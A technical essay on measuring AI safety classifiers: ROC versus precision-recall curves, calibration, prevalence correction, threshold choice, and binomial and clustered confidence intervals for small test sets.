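A precision-recall curve plots precision against detection rate as the threshold moves. Unlike an ROC curve, it changes with prevalence. Random scores give a flat line at a precision equal to the prevalence, so the baseline is 0.001 when prevalence is 0.1%. The curve is usually summarized by the area under it, the AUPRC. Researchers have long disagreed about which curve to use when positive cases are rare.

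Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue for precision-recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive items mixed with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones, and the ROC curves looked the same in both cases. At one point on one curve, the classifier found 500 positives in both datasets but raised 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data, so its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

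They also compared real programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, short regulatory molecules. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, the program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054. Another program had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106, so someone choosing between the two would pick a different program depending on the measure.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to prefer AUPRC. They found 424 papers that claim AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation. Their own analysis starts by setting the threshold *t* at the score of a randomly chosen positive item. If *F*(*t*) is the false-positive rate there and *Q*(*t*) is the share of all items scoring above *t*, then

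$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{Q(t)}\right]$$

AUROC gives equal weight to false positives at every such threshold. AUPRC divides by *Q*(*t*), which is small when the threshold is high, so it gives extra weight to false positives with high scores. Suppose a new version of the classifier swaps a harmful prompt in the invented test set with the harmless one ranked just above it. AUROC rises by one millionth wherever the pair is in the ranking, but AUPRC rises more if the pair is near the top.

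McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, and AUROC when misses are worse or when nobody knows how bad each error is. They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups where positives are more common. In one simulation, they repeatedly adjusted a model to raise its AUPRC on two groups, with 5% and 1% positives. The ranking improved in the 5% group and got worse in the 1% group. Results on four real datasets were mixed, but the effect was clearer where prevalence differed more between groups. A safety classifier could have the same problem if misuse were more common in one language than in another.

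Much of the disagreement disappears when the precision-recall curve is considered separately from the area under it. Saito and Rehmsmeier's best evidence is about what people can see in a plot. McDermott and colleagues accept that a precision-recall curve may be more informative than an ROC curve under imbalance, but they object to choosing between models by the area. Neither the area under the precision-recall curve nor the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) suits a classifier that has to run at a very low false-positive rate, since both include thresholds that nobody would use. False-positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC plot's width, so a classifier that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

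A more direct measure is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends this measure because most real prompts are harmless and even a modest false-positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. Many published evaluations don't include the figures needed to calculate it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed defences against poisoned documents, which attackers plant where a language model will retrieve them, and found 12 with no reported false-positive rate at the threshold they would use.

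In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) show that a classifier can become more accurate yet catch fewer harmful cases at a low false-positive rate. They trained a small language model to classify text as safe or unsafe and tested it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised accuracy, and at the default threshold the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe text with a false-positive rate of 15.3%. When they raised the threshold to bring false positives down to 1%, it caught only 13.8%, compared with 40.0% for the version that answered directly. The pattern held for most of the models and datasets. One exception was in a related task, spotting answers that a source document doesn't support, where a larger model caught 70.6% of such answers with reasoning and 26.6% without on a set of questions about Covid.

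Fixing the false-positive rate also makes comparisons fairer, as long as both systems are tested on the same harmless prompts. Fomin tested two off-the-shelf detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. One flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of injections hidden in documents and none of the plainly harmful requests, which it wasn't built to catch. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Neither detection rate is very informative without the false-positive rate. A third system, a language model prompted to give a verdict, had no adjustable threshold, so Fomin adjusted the activation-based classifier to match its false-positive rate of 3.5%. At that rate, the classifier caught 68.2% of hidden injections and the prompted model caught 46.0%.

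### What a score of 0.9 means

So far the scores have only needed to rank prompts, but some decisions also require them to be probabilities. If a classifier has good probability calibration, about 90% of the prompts it scores at 0.9 are harmful.

Most safety classifiers that are language models answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Evaluators get a score by rescaling the probabilities the model assigned to those two words so that they add up to 1. Calibration studies often convert this score into confidence, the probability the model assigned to the verdict it chose. If a prompt has a 0.1 probability of being unsafe, for example, the verdict is "safe" with 0.9 confidence.

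The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators sort the verdicts into *M* bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 95%, but only 80% of them are correct. For the other 40, its average confidence is 60%, and 60% of them are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

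The result depends partly on the bins. Bins of equal width can leave almost every verdict in the top bin, while bins with equal numbers of verdicts avoid this. With few verdicts per bin, chance alone creates gaps, which don't cancel out because the formula takes absolute values. A small test set therefore tends to overstate the error. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Both also reward scores that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so they don't measure calibration alone.

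Published classifiers are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies. Most verdicts from several models had over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. But ECE doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. On a set of adversarial prompts, one classifier had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at least 86% of its verdicts were right, so overconfidence can explain at most 14 points of the ECE. The rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

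*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models on seven balanced benchmarks and found that a model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still detect harmful content poorly. Of the five general-purpose language models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE (12.7%) but missed 54% of harmful content. Splitting ECE by the true label was more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because the model confidently flagged most harmless content.

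The usual fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling. It converts the score *p* to its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides by a number *T*, and converts back. Evaluators choose the *T* that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled data set aside for this. A *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. Hu's fitted values ranged from 2.7, which would turn a score of 0.99 into 0.85, to 9.0, which would turn it into 0.62. Scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

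Temperature scaling keeps prompts in the same order, so it can't improve the ROC curve or the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. It also keeps every score on the same side of 0.5, but any other threshold has to move with the scores, or the classifier will flag a different set of prompts.

It also can't separate tied scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a classifier that writes out its reasoning before judging text and images. The classifier put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Chegini and colleagues observed how such scores arise by stopping a model at each point in its reasoning and reading its score. For one safe prompt, the model's probability that the prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

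Na's own classifier, ResponseGuard, gives a score without reasoning. Its expected calibration error was 4.3%, and temperature scaling cut it to 1.5%. Good calibration doesn't guarantee few false alarms. When ResponseGuard checked replies after every sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful replies early but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose that threshold to intercept harmful replies early rather than to keep the false-positive rate low.

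Another way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is. Hu found that these stated scores were better calibrated than word probabilities for all six general-purpose models tested, but Chegini and colleagues found them much worse at strict thresholds. When one model answered directly, its stated confidence detected no harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate on five of nine safety datasets. This is probably because models give only a few round numbers, so large groups of prompts share the same score.

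*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the best classifier depends on the measure. The paper's LLaDA-Guard had a lower average ECE than Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (0.0875 compared with 0.1384) and the highest average F1 at a threshold of 0.5, but Qwen3Guard had the highest average AUPRC. The contrast was strongest on ToxicChat, where one version of Qwen3Guard had an AUPRC of 90.5 and an F1 of 69.0, while LLaDA-Guard had an AUPRC of 84.5 and an F1 of 77.6. Qwen3Guard ranked those prompts better overall, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it, so an operator who can choose another threshold might well prefer it.

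### Correcting a probability for real traffic

Even a perfectly calibrated score is calibrated only for the mix of prompts used to check it. Lek and colleagues, for example, convert their score to a probability on the assumption that harmful and harmless content are equally common. For any other prevalence, the probability needs a correction. If the score is calibrated at prevalence π and the traffic has prevalence π′, Bayes' rule gives

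$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.9 means the odds of harm are 9 to 1. The odds before seeing the score are 1 to 1 on a balanced test set and 1 to 999 in the invented traffic. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

| Score calibrated on balanced data | Probability of harm at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
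| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

If the classifier were calibrated on the invented test set, where 20% of prompts are harmful, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a 3.5% chance that a prompt in traffic is harmful. In either case, a reviewer who sees "90% likely to be harmful" beside a prompt could be badly misled.

The correction assumes that harmful prompts get the same spread of scores in traffic as in the test, and that harmless prompts do too. If the test's harmful prompts are all elaborate attacks and most harmful traffic is blunt requests, the corrected probability will still be wrong. The only direct way to check is to label some real traffic and compare the corrected probabilities with the labels.

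Low ECE on real traffic is also easy to achieve, so it is weak evidence that a classifier works. In the invented traffic, a program that scored every prompt at 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Three ways to choose the threshold

For a million prompts from the invented traffic, the three operating points measured earlier give these results:

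| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged (of 1,000) | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 920 | 9,990 | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 960 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

**A cost rule** suits operators who can put a rough price on both kinds of error. Let a false alarm cost *c*<sub>FP</sub> and a miss cost *c*<sub>FN</sub>. If a prompt has probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>FP</sub> on average, and letting it through costs *p* *c*<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging costs no more than letting it through when

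$$p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should flag every prompt with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. That 1% is the probability in real traffic. If 1 in 1,000 prompts in traffic is harmful, it corresponds to a threshold of about 0.91 on a score calibrated on balanced data.

If scores aren't calibrated, operators can apply the same reasoning to measured operating points. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 120 more harmful prompts and adds 8,991 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 75 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it further to 0.5 catches another 40 and adds 39,960 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad.

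Some studies choose the threshold that maximises the sum of detection rate and specificity, a criterion known as the Youden index. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) did this with 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, maximising the index implicitly treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The invented classifier has the same index at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5, although the lower threshold produces five times as many false alarms.

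Costs can also change which classifier is best. Hu compared the general-purpose models by the expected cost per item, where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

$$R = (1-\pi)F + \pi\lambda(1-D)$$

At a prevalence of 1%, OLMo had the lowest cost of any model, about 0.15, even with λ at 10 and despite missing over half of the harmful content. But flagging nothing would have had a cost of only 0.10, so under these assumptions none of the models was worth running at its default threshold. Comparing a model's cost with the costs of flagging nothing and flagging everything is a quick check on whether the assumed costs make sense.

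The rule is much less useful for rare, catastrophic misuse, because the harm of a miss is then mostly a guess. Raising the guess from 1,000 to 100,000 times the harm of a false alarm lowers the required probability from 0.1% to 0.001%.

**A false-positive limit** suits a classifier that blocks users directly, especially when people can't agree on how bad a miss is. The operator decides what share of harmless prompts the classifier may flag, then chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within that limit. This doesn't require knowing the prevalence, putting a number on the harm from each error, or having calibrated probabilities. With a limit of 0.1%, the invented classifier's threshold would be 0.9. Because the false-positive rate is measured on one sample, the threshold needs some margin to stay within the limit on new prompts. A classifier with only a few distinct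 scores may have no threshold near the limit.

A limit on the false positive rate does not control misses. The reasoning classifier that Chegini and colleagues trained met a 1% limit but missed 86% of unsafe text. Operators should also set a minimum detection rate, and improve or replace the classifier if no threshold meets both requirements.

**A review-capacity limit** suits a system in which people check the flagged prompts. If reviewers can handle 2,000 prompts a day out of a million, the operator sends them the 2,000 highest-scoring prompts. In the invented traffic, a threshold of 0.9 sends them 1,799 prompts, of which 800 are harmful. Only the order of the scores matters, mostly near the top, and AUPRC also gives more weight to improvements there.

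This rule works poorly during an attack. If harmful prompts tripled to 3,000 a day, the same threshold would produce about 3,400 flags. Reviewers could handle only 2,000, so the operator would have to raise the threshold just as more harmful prompts were arriving. Extra review capacity for surges would help, as would automatically blocking the highest-scoring prompts.

Some researchers propose sending reviewers the least confident verdicts instead. In Na's tests, sending them the least confident half reduced the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. On Hu's balanced benchmarks, the same policy cut the average error rate from 26% to 15%. But half of a million prompts a day is far more than most review teams can check, and these results don't show how well the method works when reviewers can see only one prompt in 500.

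### Counting errors at the chosen threshold

Once the threshold is fixed, evaluators can apply the product's exact rule to every test item and count the errors. Some software instead reads the error rates off an ROC curve, which is less reliable.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) reanalysed 21 published versions of a classifier that looks for copied text to stop malicious instructions spreading between AI agents. The original code reported error rates at a threshold of 0.5. When no item had exactly that score, it interpolated linearly between the nearest thresholds on either side. For one version, this gave a false-positive rate of 0.500036, whereas direct counting gave 0.0153 (23 false alarms among 1,500 harmless items). Direct counting changed the false-positive rate for 19 of the 21 versions, and at least one of the two error rates for all 21.

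The version with the largest error was a decision stump, a classifier that applies one yes-or-no test and so has only two possible scores, presumably one near 0 and the other near 1. A threshold at the high score flags 1.5% of harmless items, and a threshold at the low score flags all of them. The straight line between these two points gives about 50% at the halfway threshold, but every threshold between the two scores actually flags 1.5%.

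Connecting points with straight lines is valid when calculating the area under an ROC curve, because an operator could reach any point on a line by choosing randomly between the thresholds at its two ends. Xiao's corrections therefore left the AUROC unchanged. A deployed classifier with one fixed threshold doesn't choose randomly, so its error rates jump from one value to the next when the operator changes the threshold. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that straight lines are wrong in precision-recall plots even for calculating the area, because precision doesn't change linearly between two points.

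The evaluation code has to treat scores equal to the threshold the same way the product does. If a classifier gives thousands of prompts a score of exactly 1, the rule "flag scores of at least 1" flags all of them, while "flag scores above 1" flags none.

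## Error bars and sample sizes for small test sets

Counting errors at the chosen threshold gives a rate, and that rate needs an interval around it. The most common interval uses the normal approximation, also known as the Wald interval. For an error rate $\hat p$ measured on *n* independent items, its formula is

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and the square root is the standard error. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of many independent observations: from sample to sample, they vary in roughly a bell curve. For the invented classifier's 40 misses in 500 adversarial prompts, the interval is 5.6% to 10.4% if the prompts are independent.

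Suppose a classifier catches all 200 harmful prompts in a test set. The estimated miss rate is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. That interval is too narrow, because a classifier with a true miss rate of 1% would catch all 200 prompts in 13% of such tests.

The exact upper bound comes from the probability of a clean result. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

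$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 200 prompts, the exact bound is 1.49%, and the rule-of-three approximation gives 1.5%. (The three is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded.) Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to published safety benchmarks. One popular set has 520 prompts, and if a model gives no harmful replies to them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful replies to those 520 prompts 59% of the time.

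### Three better intervals

The normal approximation goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the estimated rate, which may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval instead includes every rate *p* that is within *z* standard errors of the estimate, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

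The centre of this interval is the error rate you would get by adding about two errors and two correct results to the data. This adjustment keeps the interval's width above zero and its limits between 0 and 1.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which a result with *x* errors or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which *x* errors or more would have a 2.5% chance. Software calculates both from the Beta distribution. If *B*(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the value below which a share *q* of a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution lies, the limits are

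$$B(0.025;\,x,\,n-x+1)\quad\text{and}\quad B(0.975;\,x+1,\,n-x)$$

The lower limit is 0 when *x* is 0, and the upper limit is 1 when *x* equals *n*.

The third interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes about the rate before the test. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the distribution after the test is Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1), and the interval covers its middle 95%:

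$$B(0.025;\,x+1,\,n-x+1)\quad\text{to}\quad B(0.975;\,x+1,\,n-x+1)$$

Another common choice, the Jeffreys interval, adds a half instead of one to each count.

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 errors in 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% | 0.01% to 1.8% |
| 2 errors in 2,000 | −0.04% to 0.24% | 0.03% to 0.36% | 0.01% to 0.36% | 0.03% to 0.36% |
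| 40 errors in 500 | 5.6% to 10.4% | 5.9% to 10.7% | 5.8% to 10.7% | 5.9% to 10.7% |

(The upper limits in the first row are higher than 1.49% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end.)

The Wilson interval is a good default for a single rate measured on independent items. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes it as often recommended for general use and calls the normal approximation too erratic for that purpose. For some true rates, the coverage of a 95% Wilson interval (how often it contains the true rate) can be slightly below 95%.

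Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, so it suits claims that someone has to defend, such as "the false-positive rate is below 0.1%". Its intervals are somewhat wider as a result. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that many regard it as the gold standard, but also as overly conservative unless the sample is quite large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, uses both methods, with Wilson intervals for its proportions and Clopper–Pearson bounds for zero counts.

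The Beta posterior suits evaluators who want to state the probability that the rate is below some limit, or who need a model they can extend to clusters. Its weakness is that the result depends on the prior. A developer who assumed in advance that misses were rare would get a lower and narrower interval from the same data, so a safety report should use a flat prior or show how much the result changes under different priors.

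### When the normal approximation is good enough

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often these intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and repeated this five times. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% even in the smaller evaluations.

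The shortfall is probably worse for safety classifiers. The 92.5% is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, while a useful classifier has a miss rate near zero, where the normal approximation is least reliable. A classifier with a true miss rate of 2% will have no misses in 13% of 100-prompt tests, and each of those tests gives an interval of 0% to 0%. Those intervals exclude the true rate, so coverage can't exceed 87%.

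Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly in the simulations. The bootstrap draws items from the test set at random with replacement, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. If the test set has no misses, no resample can have any, so the interval again has zero width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly every simulation with fewer than 100 items, and recommends Wilson intervals for yes-or-no results.

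The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas don't apply to F1 because it isn't a simple proportion. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) adds one imaginary item to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before bootstrapping. In simulations where 10% of items were positive, this brought coverage for F1 to about 95% in almost every condition, while the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% with 100 items or fewer. Bowyer and colleagues get similar results by sampling the four cell probabilities from a Bayesian posterior and calculating F1 for each sample.

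Miller (2024) makes the best-known case for the normal approximation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller argues that the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with many questions and finite-variance scores, and that bootstrapping is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for evaluations with thousands of items. Both papers recommend reporting error bars on every result and accounting for related questions when calculating them.

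Miller recommends the normal approximation without giving a minimum sample size, and one of the worked examples has 164 questions. Bowyer and colleagues object to using it on smaller tests. They argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that Wilson and Bayesian intervals are just as easy to calculate and no worse on large samples.

For safety classifiers, the same argument holds even with thousands of items, because the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the number of errors as well as the number of items. At a threshold of 0.9, the invented classifier flagged 2 of 2,000 harmless prompts. With only two false alarms, the approximation gives a negative lower limit for the false alarm rate and an upper limit about a third too low.

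### Prompts that share a template

All four intervals assume that the items are independent, but the invented classifier's test prompts come in 50 clusters of ten, one for each template, and prompts in the same cluster tend to succeed or fail together.

Miller adapts the clustered standard error, a standard tool in the social sciences, to evaluations. Score each prompt 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and let $d_{ci}$ be the score of prompt *i* in template *c* minus the overall miss rate. Then

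$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i\lt j}d_{ci}\,d_{cj}}$$

The first term is the square of the ordinary standard error. The second sums a contribution from every pair of prompts within a template. The contribution is positive if the classifier caught both or missed both, and negative if it missed only one. If prompts within a template are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel. If they always share the same outcome, each template counts as a single observation.

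When every template has the same number of prompts, a quicker calculation gives the same clustered standard error. Suppose the invented classifier's misses by template are 9, 8, 6, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 in eleven templates and zero in the other 39. The average is 0.8 misses per template. The evaluators subtract 0.8 from each of the 50 counts, square the differences and add them up, which gives 202. The clustered standard error is √202 divided by 500, or 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if the prompts were independent.

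Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks each maths question in ten languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

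The ratio depends on the size of the clusters and on how similar the results within them are. Survey statisticians measure that similarity by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. With *m* items per cluster, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

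The effective sample size, *n*<sub>eff</sub>, is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. For the counts above, ρ is about 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 500 prompts give the same precision as about 91 independent ones. Putting 91 and 8% into the Wilson formula gives an interval of about 4.0% to 15.4%, compared with 5.9% to 10.7% for 500 independent prompts.

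Published values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* collected 20 answers to each prompt and had a ρ of 0.26, so its 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its ρ was about 0.9, which cut thousands of questions to an effective sample of about 130 and widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Neither study tested safety classifiers, but a high ρ is plausible for attack templates, because prompts that share a template disguise the request in the same way.

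When ρ is high, adding new templates increases the effective sample size much more than adding requests to existing ones. With ρ at 0.5, doubling the invented test to 20 requests per template would raise the effective sample size only from 91 to 95. Doubling the number of templates instead would raise it to 182.

Repeated replies to the same prompt are also a cluster. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. The developers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, and the card reported that 4 prompts produced at least one reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual replies, but the rate of harmful replies can't be calculated because the card doesn't include how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

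### Too few clusters

The clustered standard error is an estimate, and it needs a reasonable number of clusters to be reliable. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, says the clusters must be independent and the analyst must know which cluster each item belongs to. Even then, the theory guarantees the right coverage only as the sample grows. With few clusters, standard errors tend to be too small.

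Error bars can be too narrow when they treat related test items as independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew repeated tests of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that generates many variants of each template. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals that assumed independent problems were about equally wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

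Resampling whole templates in the bootstrap helped, but coverage was still only 93% with 20 templates and 85% with 10. On a coding benchmark, where the clusters were software repositories, the same method had 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, because a single repository contains no information about how much repositories differ.

One remedy is to widen the interval to reflect the number of clusters. Anglin multiplies the effective sample size by (*z*/*t*)², where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, and then uses the Wilson formula as before. For 50 templates, this widens the invented classifier's interval only slightly, to 3.9%–15.7%. If the 500 prompts had come from five templates of 100 prompts each, with the same miss rate and the same ρ, the interval would be 0.7%–52%.

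Anglin tested the correction on texts grouped by author. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, it raised the coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval, which is closely related to Wilson's, from 93.0% to 94.7%. Those simulations had a ρ of only about 0.1, so they are weaker evidence that the correction works for attack templates with a much higher ρ.

The correction also needs a value for ρ, which can't be estimated reliably from a handful of clusters. Qiu takes it from earlier results or from a pilot that uses different templates, then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the maths tests, even with ten templates. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources and warns that ρ is specific to each combination of model and benchmark. A value measured on one classifier may therefore be wrong for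 another.

Qiu's method failed when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage of only 76% for ten templates. A miss rate after repeated attempts is the same kind of measure, so evaluators shouldn't assume the method works for it.

Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. In their simulations of small clustered tests, it was the only method with the right coverage at every size. Normal intervals with Miller's clustered standard error had coverage that was too low. The Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of model it assumes, but it is still a reasonable choice for someone with ten or twenty templates and no pilot data.

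Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that implements several of these methods, including Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Its documentation warns that both intervals assume independent items. The cluster bootstrap avoids that assumption but needs many clusters.

### No misses in clustered data

These corrections fail when a classifier misses nothing. If the invented classifier had caught all 500 prompts, every difference from the average would be zero, so the clustered standard error would also be zero and the formula for ρ would divide zero by zero. With no misses, the data would contain no information about whether misses cluster.

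Evaluators can still report two bounds that need no estimate of ρ. If the prompts are independent, no misses in 500 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6%. If the prompts in a template always share the same outcome, the test contains only 50 observations, and the upper bound is 5.8%. The second bound holds for any ρ as long as the templates are independent draws from the population of interest, because taking one prompt from each template leaves 50 independent prompts with no misses.

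A bound between these two requires an assumed ρ, from a pilot or a similar test. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own miss rate and those rates follow a Beta distribution. For an average miss rate *p*, the chance of catching all *m* prompts in a template is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j},\qquad \alpha=\frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho},\quad \beta=\frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

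Raising this to the power of the number of templates gives the chance of a clean test. The upper bound is the *p* at which that chance is 5%. With 50 templates of ten items each and ρ = 0.5, the upper bound is 2.0%.

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Doing so here would give 3.2%. The beta-binomial answer depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, so it is not exact either. If about 6% of templates got past the classifier half the time and the rest never did, ρ would also be close to 0.5, but the bound would be 2.9%. A report could therefore say that the classifier missed none of 500 prompts from 50 templates, and that the upper bound on the miss rate is between 0.6% and 5.8% depending on how strongly misses cluster, or 2% to 3% if ρ is about 0.5.

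### How many items to test

The zero-error formula also works in reverse. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below a limit, evaluators need 59 harmless items with no false alarm for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each false alarm they allow increases the requirement:

| Limit on the false-positive rate | No false alarms | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
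| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Before the test, evaluators have to choose how many false alarms to allow. If they start with 2,995 items, see one false alarm and then extend the test to 4,742, they give the classifier two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

These are the smallest tests that can support each claim, and a good classifier will often fail them. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the bottom row, has a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 items without a false alarm. A test of about 19,400 items that allows up to 12 false alarms supports the same claim, and this classifier would pass it about 82% of the time.

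Estimating a rate takes many more items than showing that it is below a limit. For a rare error, the margin should be a fraction of the rate itself, since an estimate of 0.05% plus or minus one percentage point would be useless. To estimate a rate *p* within a fraction ε of its value, evaluators need about

$$n=\frac{z^2(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2\,p}$$

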